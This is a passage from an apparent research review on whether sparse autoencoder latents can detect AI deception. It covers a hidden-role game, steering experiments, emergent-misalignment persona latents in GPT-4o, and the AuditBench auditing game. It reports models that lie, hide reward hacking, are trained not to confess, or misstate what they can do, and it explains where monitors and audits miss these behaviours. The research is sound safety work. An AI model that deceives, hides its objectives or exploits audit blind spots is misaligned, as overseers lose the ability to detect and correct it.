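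All 38 models lied at least once, but even a model that lies in only one game out of five has an 89 percent chance of lying at least once in ten. Each model played between 2 and 30 games, and some records were lost when a hosting service closed. The lowest reported rate, 2 lies in 10 games for xAI's Grok 3, is doubtful because, according to a figure caption, only two of the ten Grok games remain. Political content doesn't explain the lies, since all six models tested with snails and slugs as the factions still lied at least once.

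The prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly to win. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't draw conclusions about models that start lying unprompted. The prompt also makes the game similar to a case that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda considered unclear, in which a model is told to play a liar. The model may represent its false claim as a good move in a bluffing game, in which case a latent for deceit might not fire.

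### Four silent latents in Gemma

The first test used a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents. DeLeeuw and colleagues searched its labels on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "manipulation". Four of the latents they name were inactive in most of the lies: "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts". Only one, labelled as secrecy in interactions, fired reliably.

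The paper gives no activation rates and no comparison with honest games. The secrecy latent might fire just as reliably for an honest player, since the game is about hidden roles. The paper also doesn't identify the layer, and it calls the model Gemma 2 8B, a size Google never released. The model was presumably Gemma 2 9B.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tested Gemma on transcripts from an earlier experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played a stockbroker who trades on an illegal tip and hides this from a manager. Gemma only read these transcripts, so the latents' silence doesn't show what happens inside Gemma when it lies.

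The silence is also puzzling because the game's full rules use the word "deception" several times, and a latent for the topic of deception ought to fire there. Perhaps the shortened rules used with Gemma left those lines out, or the researchers looked only at the model's speech. Otherwise the latents must be much narrower than their labels. The paper doesn't specify which tokens counted, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

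### Steering more than 100 latents

The second test used Llama 3.3 70B and a dictionary from the company Goodfire, whose online tool lets users turn a latent down to −1 or up to +1 while the model writes. DeLeeuw and colleagues tried over 100 hand-picked latents, with labels about deception, scheming and concealment, but also about identity and reporting. The model kept claiming to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs. It lied whether the latent labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1 or +1. The tool itself worked, because turning down a latent for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

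An appendix lists three exceptions:

- Turning three latents all the way down at once occasionally prevented the lie, but the text became badly incoherent.
- Turning up a latent for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilt-laden confessions that read like public apologies.
- Turning up "people falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't.

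The last one is hard to reconcile with the claim that labelled latents have no influence on lying, although the paper gives no counts for it.

Other work on the same model also suggests that these latents affect its output. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) mainly studied whether models claim to be conscious, but they also steered Goodfire latents related to deception and roleplay, including one with the same "tactical deception" label. They steered two to four latents at a time and gave the model 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. It scored 0.44 for truthfulness with the latents turned down and 0.20 with them turned up. Some of that gap could come from amplification damaging the answers, and repeating a misconception is not the same as lying, but latents with no effect on output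 wouldn't produce the gap.

A direction that controls lying does seem to exist in a close relative of this model. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) computed deception directions for Llama 3.1 70B the way researchers compute the refusal direction. On prompts that told the model to fabricate, subtracting the direction lowered a judge model's fabrication score from 92.8 to 6.9 out of 100. Luikham changed 14 layers, from 19 to 32, whereas the Goodfire dictionary uses layer 50 of 80, where the lie may already be determined. A single latent may also be too small a part of the right direction, as it was for refusal in Gemma-2-2B. The failure to steer is therefore poor evidence that the model has no discoverable mechanism for lying.

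### Latents that recognized a trade

DeLeeuw and colleagues got a more positive result from a test on insider trading. They recombined phrases from Scheurer's scenario into 149 prompts and sorted the replies of a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model into engagement (it executes the trade), helpful (it finds the trade but doesn't execute it) and refusal (everything else). They then took the activations of all the latents, regardless of label, in two dictionaries, one for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and one for a 70-billion-parameter model. They plotted each case on a two-dimensional map that places similar activation patterns close together. Engagement and refusal formed visibly separate clusters with both dictionaries.

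To see which latents drove this, they ranked each latent by the gap between its average activity in the two groups. The top four in the smaller model had these labels:

- quantity fields in structured data
- securities market regulation
- financial trading transactions
- trade execution code patterns

None of these labels is about deceit. A reply that executes a trade contains an order with a quantity in it, and a refusal usually doesn't, so a word count might also separate the groups. The labels fit this difference in content better than they fit DeLeeuw and colleagues' reading of the latents as a sign of ethical decision-making. The categories also record whether the model traded, while the deception in Scheurer's scenario came afterwards, in the report to the manager. It is unclear whether the activations came from the replies or the prompts. If they came from the prompts, the clusters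 could reflect which phrases each prompt contained.

One test covered a handful of latents during lies, and the other covered about 65,000 latents during trades. Nobody has run the unlabelled comparison on the game, so the two tests don't show that unlabelled latents detect deception where labelled ones fail.

### Where the lie might be

At least four things could explain why the labelled latents were silent. For each one, the last column of the table gives a result that would point to it.

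| Explanation | What the dictionary contains | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No latent | Nothing that tracks the model's own lies | A probe on the raw activations detects the lies, and a probe on the latents doesn't |
| Another label | One latent that tracks them, under an unrelated name | A search through all latents finds a single good detector |
| Text about deception | Latents for the topic, which earned the label honestly | The labelled latents fire on stories about liars but not on lies |
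| Many latents | A pattern spread thinly over the dictionary | A combination of latents detects the lies, and no single one does |

These four explanations can all be true. The explanation that the labelled latents respond to text about deception explains why they did not activate during the lies, while the other three concern what the dictionary contains instead.

The published results can't distinguish between the four explanations, because all four predict that the deception-labelled latents stay silent. The secrecy latent may be a case of "another label", but confirming that would require honest games for comparison. The steering failure is evidence against any of the hundred latents being a simple switch for lying, at least at layer 50, but is otherwise compatible with everything in the table. The two tests also used different models, so no dictionary was examined in detail in both.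 The results do refute the assumption that an auditor can search for "deception", watch the latents that come up, and take their silence as evidence that the model isn't lying.

A complete loss of the signal separating lies from honest answers is less likely, since the dictionary in "Beyond Liars' Bench" kept most of it. However, that paper examined different lies and used a different dictionary.

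A better experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could give the model the Liberal role in half of the games and keep the rest of the transcript the same. The sentence "I am a Liberal" would then be true in half of the games and false in the others. Any latent that fires only on the false version tracks either the lie or the assigned role. Researchers could distinguish these with a third set of games in which a Fascist Leader has a reason to be honest.

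DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They had no compute budget and relied on free and personal accounts. They also warn that most of their samples are too small for statistical significance. The paper's subtitle makes a much stronger claim, that current safety tools are blind.

### How the reading corpus shapes a label

A latent's label depends on the dictionary and on the text used to interpret the latent. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a labelling pipeline that samples documents from across a latent's full activation range. Many pipelines, including the one behind Neuronpedia's labels, show the labelling model only the examples that activate the latent most strongly.

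A latent might fire at strength 10 on passages about con artists and at strength 4 when the model itself lies. If the corpus used to label it contains a thousand passages about con artists, the twenty strongest examples will all come from those passages, and the label will be something like "fraud". Sampling across the whole range of strengths would help only if the corpus contained some of the model's own lies, which web text doesn't. The same latent could get a completely different label if it were labelled using transcripts of a lying model, and each label would be accurate for its corpus.

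*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the classic demonstration that a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the text used to study it. The researchers fed four collections of sentences to BERT and read the ten sentences that most activated a given neuron. On questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to song titles. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences reported events and began with a date. On novels, its top sentences described characters pulling objects out of pockets and briefcases. Across the four collections, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

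They attribute this partly to geometry. Each collection occupies its own region of activation space, where neighboring sentences tend to be about the same thing. The sentences farthest along any direction are likely to be neighbors, and so to share a topic, whether or not the direction represents anything in the model. That is why random directions looked nearly as meaningful as neurons. Dictionary latents are sparser than BERT's neurons and should be less affected, but the labelling procedure has the same weakness.

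Recent studies of dictionaries have found related problems. *From Input to Output* (2026), for example, tested latents on individual tokens placed in short templates. For one latent, Neuronpedia's 45 example texts mostly featured the English word "the". The template test found 22 tokens that activated the latent, none of which appeared in those texts. Together with related words in Italian, Arabic and other languages, these tokens suggested that the latent represents location, which no labelling model could have inferred from the 45 texts.

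Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, checked whether latents in Gemma-3-27B follow the meaning their labels describe. He selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, then tried the same sentence in other forms. At layer 53, they missed 7.3 percent of English paraphrases but 30.1 percent of Serbian translations. Serbian has two alphabets that convert letter for letter, and the latents missed 34.6 percent of sentences in Cyrillic and 25.6 percent in Latin script. Selecting latents this way probably exaggerates the gap between Serbian and the other two languages somewhat, but it can't explain the difference between the alphabets. A monitor built on a "deception" latent could likewise work in English but miss the same lie in a rarer language.

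Even in English, a latent with a good label doesn't always fire when it should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling each latent's activating examples, then counted how many activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents with high label scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. People judged 79 percent of the failed texts indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83 percent for real examples, so the failures came from the latents.

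Those 82 are 6 percent of the well-labelled latents, so if DeLeeuw's four were typical, poor sensitivity would be unlikely to explain why all four stayed silent. But the test left out the latents an auditor might care about most. Tian and colleagues needed 15 examples of each latent from 2 million tokens, which excluded any that fired much less often than once in 130,000 tokens. They also dropped latents that stopped firing when the text was shortened. Together, the two filters removed 79 percent of the latents sampled from a dictionary of a million.

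Shortened text makes lies particularly hard to recognize. Tian and colleagues kept ten tokens on either side of the one that activated the latent. In a window that size, "I am a Liberal" looks like an ordinary political statement. It is a lie because of the role assigned at the start of the game, thousands of tokens earlier. Even if a dictionary had a perfect latent for the model's own lies, a labelling model given only such windows would be working from confident claims about unrelated subjects. It might label the latent "assertive statements", and an auditor searching for "deception" would then miss it.

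Searching by label can also turn up too many latents. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 latents, though the annotators had restricted some of these in their notes to contexts such as algebra. If a dictionary had a dozen latents labelled "deception", an auditor could not tell from the labels which one, if any, was involved in a particular lie.

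### Concealment and confession

An auditor with matched examples can skip the labels and compare every latent directly. A 2026 analysis did this for a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide this. The data set has 3,573 pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that conceals the objective and one that confesses it.

The analysis ran only the final response through the model, averaged the layer-50 activations over the response's tokens, passed the average through a dictionary of 65,536 latents, and compared the two groups latent by latent. About 3,300 latents would look significant by chance at the usual 5 percent level, so the analysis required a p-value below $7.6\times10^{-7}$ (0.05 divided by 65,536). Forty-three latents passed, and they fired more strongly on concealment.

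This analysis makes the kind of comparison missing from *The Secret Agenda*, and it describes two latents that would not come up in a search for "deception". One fires on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model, I'm designed to", and the other on praise for the question followed by a change of subject. Both fit the "another label" explanation, although they must also fire on many innocent replies.

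It's less clear that any of these latents track the model's own concealment, because the model was reading responses from the data set rather than writing them. On the same texts, the original Llama, without the deceptive training, showed half the difference for the praise latent and an even larger difference for another, so those two at least partly reflect how evasive answers are worded. A third latent showed a difference of 0.017 in the trained model and almost none in the original, so something about the deceptive training must have produced it. Nobody has steered or deleted this latent to see whether the concealment changes.

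One of the five latents listed as passing the significance threshold has a p-value of $4.5\times10^{-6}$, about six times that threshold, so the count of 43 may be slightly off. A control on a different data set, which involved exploiting rewards but not hiding it, showed no effect. This is good evidence that the result isn't just an artifact of the method.

### Token selection as a preprocessing choice

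Averaging over the whole conversation instead of the response made the effect disappear, even though the model, layer, dictionary and labels were the same. An auditor who had started with whole conversations would have reported that the dictionary contains no sign of concealment.

Some of this is dilution. Say the prompt has $n_p$ tokens with average activation $\bar x_p$, and the response has $n_r$ tokens with average $\bar x_r$. The average over the conversation is

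$$\bar x=\frac{n_p\,\bar x_p+n_r\,\bar x_r}{n_p+n_r}$$

Both responses in a pair have the same prompt, so it cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. If the responses are equally long, the result is the original difference times $n_r/(n_p+n_r)$. With $n_p = 900$ prompt tokens and $n_r = 100$ response tokens, the difference shrinks to a tenth.

Shrinking alone shouldn't erase an effect that is consistent over thousands of pairs, because the noise from the responses shrinks too. The order of the steps probably matters more. The analysis averaged first and applied the dictionary afterwards, and a latent outputs zero whenever its input is below its threshold. Take a latent with a threshold of zero whose input averages 2 on concealing responses, 1 on confessing ones and −1 on prompts. On responses alone it gives 2 and 1. Over the whole conversation its input is

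$$0.1\times2-0.9\times1=-0.7\qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.1\times1-0.9\times1=-0.8$$

so it gives zero both times and the difference is gone. Applying the dictionary to each token first and averaging afterwards would have preserved some of it.

The choice of statistical test could have contributed. The write-up describes a paired test, but the published code runs an unpaired one, which counts all the variation between prompts as noise. The response-only version also changed the context by leaving out the question the model was supposedly evading. Running the whole conversation through the model and averaging over only the response tokens would separate the effect of context from that of pooling.

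Choosing which tokens to analyze is a preprocessing step, like dropping extreme activations or picking a layer. It discards most of the data before anyone looks at a latent, usually for convenience. Averaging across tokens works for a behavior that lasts a whole reply but obscures a brief one. A latent that fires at strength 5 on only one token out of 200 averages 0.025. Taking the maximum would keep the 5, but over a whole conversation it would also pick up mentions of deception in the prompt, including the rules of a game like DeLeeuw's.

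Luikham placed Llama 3.1 70B in scenarios that gave it a reason to deceive without telling it to. Probes on the last token of the prompt predicted whether the reply would be deceptive with an accuracy of 0.53, barely better than the 0.50 expected from guessing. Probes on the response reached 0.93. But the directions that worked best for steering came from the last prompt token. A monitor and an intervention may therefore need different tokens from the same conversation.

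The best choice also depends on the question. Karne compared latents at the last token with latents averaged over the sentence. Only the last-token latents cleanly separated sentences with the same meaning from unrelated ones. But the last token could easily be the wrong place to look for a lie told halfway through a long reply.

An auditor could compare the last prompt token, the response and the whole conversation in an afternoon, because switching between them requires no retraining. But each option adds a set of comparisons, which lowers the significance threshold. With three options, the threshold for 65,536 latents falls to about $2.5\times10^{-7}$, and one more of the five latents listed for concealment would no longer pass, because its p-value is $4.0\times10^{-7}$.

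## A misaligned-persona latent found in GPT-4o

Searching for deception labels failed in *The Secret Agenda*, but researchers who compared OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning that made it misbehave found a latent that could turn the misbehavior up or down. They built the dictionary from ordinary pretraining documents, with no examples of the misbehaving model. This result is the best evidence against the view that dictionaries always lose safety-relevant mechanisms.

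### Narrow training, broad misbehavior

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, whereas the original GPT-4o never did. For example, when a user complained about a husband, the fine-tuned model suggested hiring a hitman.

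The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for example to use in teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the intent behind the answers as well as their content. This could happen if the model already represents malicious characters and fine-tuning strengthens that representation.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a representation. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight domains, from health to car maintenance. All the bad datasets caused broad misalignment, and the matching good ones did not.

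### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on residual stream activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using pretraining documents as input and TopK to keep 64 latents per token. They then applied the dictionary unchanged to the chat model before and after fine-tuning.

The search had four steps:

1. **Rank the latents.** They ran both models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each latent, they averaged the activation over all tokens outside the system message and computed the change, $\Delta_i=\bar z_{i,\text{after}}-\bar z_{i,\text{before}}$. They averaged this change over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 latents that increased most.
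2. **Steer the original model.** They added each latent's direction $d_i$ to every token's activation, $x\leftarrow x+s\,n\,d_i$, where $n$ is the typical length of an activation at that layer. They used a strength of $s=0.4$ for all 1,000 latents and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment. For those, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest one that left at most 10 percent of answers incoherent.
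3. **Steer the misaligned models the other way.** Ten latents strongly increased misalignment in GPT-4o when added and reduced it in the fine-tuned models when subtracted.
4. **Interpret the latents.** They read the web text and chat conversations that activated each of the ten most strongly, with help from a labelling model.

The latent with the strongest effect on misalignment had the tenth-largest increase, so the paper calls it #10. The other nine latents on the final list ranked between 31st and 573rd. Six of these involved sarcasm, understatement or scathing criticism, and three involved fiction or first-person writing. None of the nine latents that increased more than #10 made the list. Ranking by change produced a shortlist, but to pick out the important latents, the researchers needed a behavior they could measure while steering.

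### What latent #10 represents

On web text, latent #10 fires most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters. Its short description, "toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships", does not mention AI models. Chat data was more informative, because the latent fires there on jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation was higher on these persona jailbreaks than on harmless prompts 96 percent of the time, and higher than on other jailbreaks 93 percent of the time. When Wang and colleagues added the latent to GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil villain. They named it the "toxic persona" latent.

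Another experiment tested why fine-tuning would strengthen the misaligned-persona latent. Adding the latent to the original model, without any training, made the model better at predicting the answers in every bad-advice dataset and worse at predicting those in almost all the good-advice datasets. Acting like a bad character makes bad advice more likely, so training on bad advice strengthens the whole character.

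The latent was sometimes more sensitive than the behavioral test. Its activation rose substantially when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score first rose at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. An auditor monitoring latent #10 would have had an early warning, but would have known to monitor it only because other models had already shown misaligned behavior.

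In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating on programming tests. The model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but it was more likely than the original to state answers that it could only have obtained with tools it didn't have. Latent #10 was also more active in this model. The researchers then repeated the ranking with prompts from three tests of deceptive and related behavior, and found a latent that fires on conversations where one character deceives another. Adding this latent to the original GPT-4o raised its scores on all three tests.

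This supports the idea that a model can use the same feature to read about deception and to deceive. But the study was preliminary, and adding a latent shows only that the latent can cause deception, not that the cheating model relied on it to deceive.

### Latents that became less active

Ranking latents only by how much they increase misses part of the mechanism. In OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), Tom Dupré la Tour examined the 1,000 latents that decreased most. Restoring the one with the largest decrease brought misalignment below 1 percent in all the misaligned models, and less than 1 percent of answers were incoherent.

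On web text, this latent fires on instructional and explanatory writing. In chats, it fires most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and Dupré la Tour concluded that it represents the assistant's persona. An auditor who saw only the web-text label would have had little reason to connect it with safety.

### Replication in open-weight models

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, found similar latents in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their dictionaries had 131,072 latents each and were trained on 500 million activations from the chat models. About 70 percent of the text came from the Pile, 30 percent from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and about 0.5 percent from insecure code and bad medical advice, the kinds of data that cause emergent misalignment.

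They fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice and recorded activations at the last token before the reply. Instead of comparing latent activations, they took the difference between the models' average activations and ranked latents by their cosine similarity to it:

$$\cos\big(\bar x_{\text{after}}-\bar x_{\text{before}},\,d_i\big)$$

The top 200 latents included ones for evil jailbreak personas and psychological manipulation in Llama, and ones for fictional villains and sarcasm in Qwen. Deleting ten selected latents from each misaligned model significantly reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it.

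Many of these latents also became stronger after training on good medical advice, though usually by less. An increase alone is therefore weak evidence of misalignment, and an auditor needs a harmlessly fine-tuned model for comparison. The ranking was fairly stable when Arditi and Chen repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds. All ten Llama latents ranked in the top 200 every time. Five of the ten Qwen latents did so every time, and nine did so at least twice. These repeats used the same dictionaries, so they don't show whether a newly trained dictionary would contain the same latents.

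Arditi and Chen also trained Llama dictionaries on different mixtures of text. The one trained only on pretraining text had substantially fewer relevant latents than those trained on mixtures that included chat data. Chat data worked well even without the misaligned examples, so the original result probably didn't depend on including them. Arditi and Chen are not highly confident in this comparison, but it agrees with the refusal experiment in Qwen. OpenAI may have succeeded with pretraining text alone because of its dictionary's much larger scale.

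In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended the search to two Gemma models. They used Arditi and Chen's dictionaries for Llama and Qwen, and Google's for Gemma. In each model, they ranked latents by how much they changed, picked candidates whose labels suggested a link to misalignment, and steered the version fine-tuned on harmless data with one latent at a time. The table shows the highest misalignment rates reached while at most 10 percent of steered answers were incoherent. The last column gives each model's highest rate after fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security data.

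| Model | Latents tried | Latents that caused misalignment | Best rate with one latent | Highest rate after bad fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 27% |

In both Gemma models, a single latent caused more misalignment than fine-tuning did. The strongest, in Gemma 3, fires on attempts to put the assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode, much like latent #10 in GPT-4o. As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with 50 random latents each, drawn from the same top 200. Their best misalignment rates averaged 0.2 percent or less, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the selected latents. The labels therefore helped with selection, although four out of five selected latents still failed.

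Most of the top 200 latents had no apparent connection with alignment, and the size of a latent's change did not predict the effect of steering it. An auditor who ranked latents by change and examined only the first few could easily have missed the important ones.

### Safety-relevant latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues found safety-relevant latents without comparing two models. They wrote prompts about a concept, looked for latents that fired on all of them, and excluded those that also fired on contrasting prompts. The latents they found in Claude 3 Sonnet included ones for secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns, biding time while hiding strength, and sycophantic praise. The dictionaries' training data contained no text in the chat format used to fine-tune Claude.

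The researchers tested these latents by fixing a latent's activation at a multiple of its highest observed value. At five times the maximum, the secrecy latent made Claude plan in its scratchpad to lie to the user. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Claude normally pointed out that the saying was old, but with the sycophancy latent at five times its maximum, it praised the user as an unmatched genius.

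In one test, Claude told an untruth without being steered. The researchers asked it to forget a word, and it claimed that it had, although its architecture makes this impossible. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When the researchers set that latent to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. Steering with a latent for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. A search for "deception" would have missed both latents. Steering with them corrected the untruth, but they may have played no part in causing it.

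Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into such latents. A model trained on many stories of betrayal and flattery should represent both, even if it never betrays or flatters anyone. They add that they haven't shown any of the latents to be useful for safety, and they consider it more important to learn when the latents activate. Steering with values far above the normal range can't show this. The GPT-4o result is stronger evidence because fine-tuning made #10 more active, and subtracting it reduced misbehavior that the model already showed.

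### What the search depended on

The persona latents were easier for the researchers to find because the concept was plausibly common in human writing, they had already seen the misbehavior, and they had the model from before fine-tuning.

Vetter and colleagues provide some evidence that the concept is common. They ran a million web documents through the models and found that the misalignment latents fired most strongly on text such as descriptions of villains, accounts of domination and sarcastic commentary. Even around the 30,000th document in the ranking, activation was between a fifteenth and a third of its level around the 1,000th. If the documents average 1,000 tokens, these latents fire at least once per 33,000 tokens or so. By the frequency threshold from Claude 3 Sonnet, that is often enough for the concept to get a latent even in a dictionary of 131,000. The estimate is rough, partly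 because the sample gave equal space to 24 topics. It also covers only latents that the dictionaries already contained, so it doesn't measure how many other safety-relevant features they missed.

An auditor looking for an unknown mechanism can't tell in advance whether it resembles something common in human writing. Acting like a cartoon villain is common there, but quietly giving worse answers when the context suggests nobody will check might not be.

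That auditor also has no known misbehavior to start from. Wang and colleagues tested how much this matters by repeating the ranking with examples from the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. An auditor could plausibly have found all four by reading the first 100 labels, but would have needed the fine-tuning data. Steering would also have been much less useful, because the auditor would not have known which misbehavior to measure.

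An outside auditor may also lack the earlier model. Even a developer would rarely get such a clean comparison, because ordinary post-training is much longer and changes many things at once. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was relatively easy because the fine-tuning was brief and narrow and the misbehavior was obvious. Like a difference SAE, the ranking could miss a deceptive tendency that the original model already had.

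An auditor may not always need an earlier model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes extracting a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists. An auditor could check a new model against such directions, provided the problem involves a persona that someone thought to extract.

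## What the tool showed the auditor: AuditBench and a sandbagging audit

The researchers who found the persona latent in GPT-4o already knew how the fine-tuned models misbehaved. In an auditing game, by contrast, one team plants a behavior in a model and another has to find it without being told what it is. These games test the last stage of the pipeline, between a finished dictionary and the auditor's conclusion, where a useful latent can still be missed.

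### Fourteen behaviors and an automated investigator

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others depend on context, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or being skeptical of AI regulation when a user brings up specific legislation.

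Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models to show each behavior. Two learned it from conversations that demonstrate it, and two from 40,000 invented documents reporting that PRISM-4 behaves this way. They then trained all the models not to confess. Half learned from answers with the confession edited out. The other half trained with KTO, a method that also penalizes the original confessions, and these models confessed least.

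The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it also gets a tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits up to ten guesses, and another model judges whether any of them describes the hidden behavior. The agent audited each target model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

### From 50 prompts to a list of labels

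The sparse autoencoder tool takes no input from the agent. It returns the labels of latents that were active while the target model processed a fixed set of 50 prompts, so an agent testing for a bias toward Russia can't use the tool to see which latents are active on a question about Ukraine.

All 50 prompts ask the model about itself, for example "What question are you hoping I never ask?" Each prompt follows a one-sentence system message introducing PRISM-4. These prompts are unlikely to trigger a behavior that depends on a topic or a type of user, so such a behavior would show up only if the model represents it when someone asks about its secrets.

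That could happen in a model that knows about its own behavior. Before the training against confession, all the document-trained models often confessed, but most of the conversation-trained ones did not confess reliably. The conversation-trained models may lack the self-knowledge that would activate a relevant latent on these prompts. The tool also appears to analyze only the prompts, not the replies. If so, it misses any feature that activates only after the model starts to answer.

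The tool reads activations at layer 50 of 80 and passes them through Goodfire's public dictionary for the original Llama 3.3 70B. A planted behavior can get through this step only if it is present at that depth and involves features that the original model already had and the dictionary had learned.

At each token, the tool keeps the 50 latents with the strongest activations, without comparing them to activations in the original model. Fine-tuning could raise a latent's activation from 0.5 to 2, and the list would still omit it if 50 others exceeded 2, as latents for grammar and chat format easily could. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in GPT-4o by ranking latents by how much their activity changed.

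The list is still far too long. If a prompt and its system message total 40 tokens, 50 prompts produce 2,000 token positions and 100,000 labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore filters the labels twice.

The first filter removes latents whose labels describe punctuation, syntax or single words. It also removes those labeled as roleplay instructions, jailbreaking, date fields or generic AI behaviors, such as an assistant explaining its limitations. Its instructions say to exclude a label when in doubt. This filter would probably remove some latents found in other audits. The strongest misalignment latent in Gemma 3 responds to a kind of jailbreak, and a latent for the year that triggered Kumar's SQL backdoor would look like a date field.

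The filter keeps labels about goals and strategic behavior, so a latent labelled "deception" should pass. But it uses only the labels, so it keeps or drops a mislabelled latent based on the wrong label, whatever the latent actually represents.

The second filter scores how well the remaining labels at each token fit together, from 0 to 1, and discards every position below 0.4. Positions with mostly generic labels and no substantive theme score below this threshold. If one latent for a rare behavior fires alongside ten unrelated ones, the tool will probably discard it with the rest. A dictionary with a single clean latent for the behavior could therefore do worse here than one that splits the behavior into several latents with related labels.

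The second filter is also instructed to reject labels about the model's identity, its capabilities and the assistant's communication style. Several of the 14 behaviors, including flattery and self-promotion, are largely matters of style.

Sheshadri and colleagues chose the 0.4 threshold using 12 models that covered six of the behaviors. For each candidate threshold, they gave a classifier the true behavior and had it judge whether the remaining labels were strong evidence for that behavior. Lower thresholds let in too much noise, and higher ones removed too many positions. They instructed the classifier to reject signals that a busy auditor would overlook, so the threshold suits strong signals, and the test provides little evidence about how it affects weak ones.

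Most of these possible losses are inferences from the tool's design. Sheshadri and colleagues do not report how many relevant latents each step removed.

### Three behaviors with different outcomes

The agent found the hidden behavior in 35.5 percent of runs when it could only chat with the model. Adding the dictionary helped little on any type of model. With the best tool, the agent found the behavior in 58.0 percent of runs. That tool had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text.

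Tools that read or edit activations did best on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, where their average success rate was 46.9 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for chat alone. On models trained with KTO, they lowered the success rate by between 3 and 4 percentage points.

The dictionary's clearest success was on a document-trained model that opposes AI regulation. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the dictionary. The tool returned latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias became apparent. In a single comparison, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Sheshadri and colleagues picked the example from 56 models, but luck is an unlikely explanation given how the agent followed up on the latents.

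None of the prompts mentions a law, but this behavior still got through, most likely because the invented documents linked the name PRISM-4 with AI regulation thousands of times and the system message contains that name. The topic may therefore have been active on every prompt. It's also a concrete topic with several related latents, which suits both filters. If this explanation is right, the tool detected the topic of the documents rather than the mechanism that makes the model argue against regulation. Researchers could test this by removing the name from the system message and checking whether the latents disappear.

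The model was also one of the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to tune their tools, so the dictionary might do worse on a new behavior of the same kind. Other tools did better on this model. An activation oracle, which describes activations in words, led to success in 14 of 16 runs, and two tools that only prompt the model did so in 15.

By contrast, none of the tools that use the model's internals helped the agent find the behavior in models that give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. The agent found it by having the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent noticed that the model treated them differently. With this method, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

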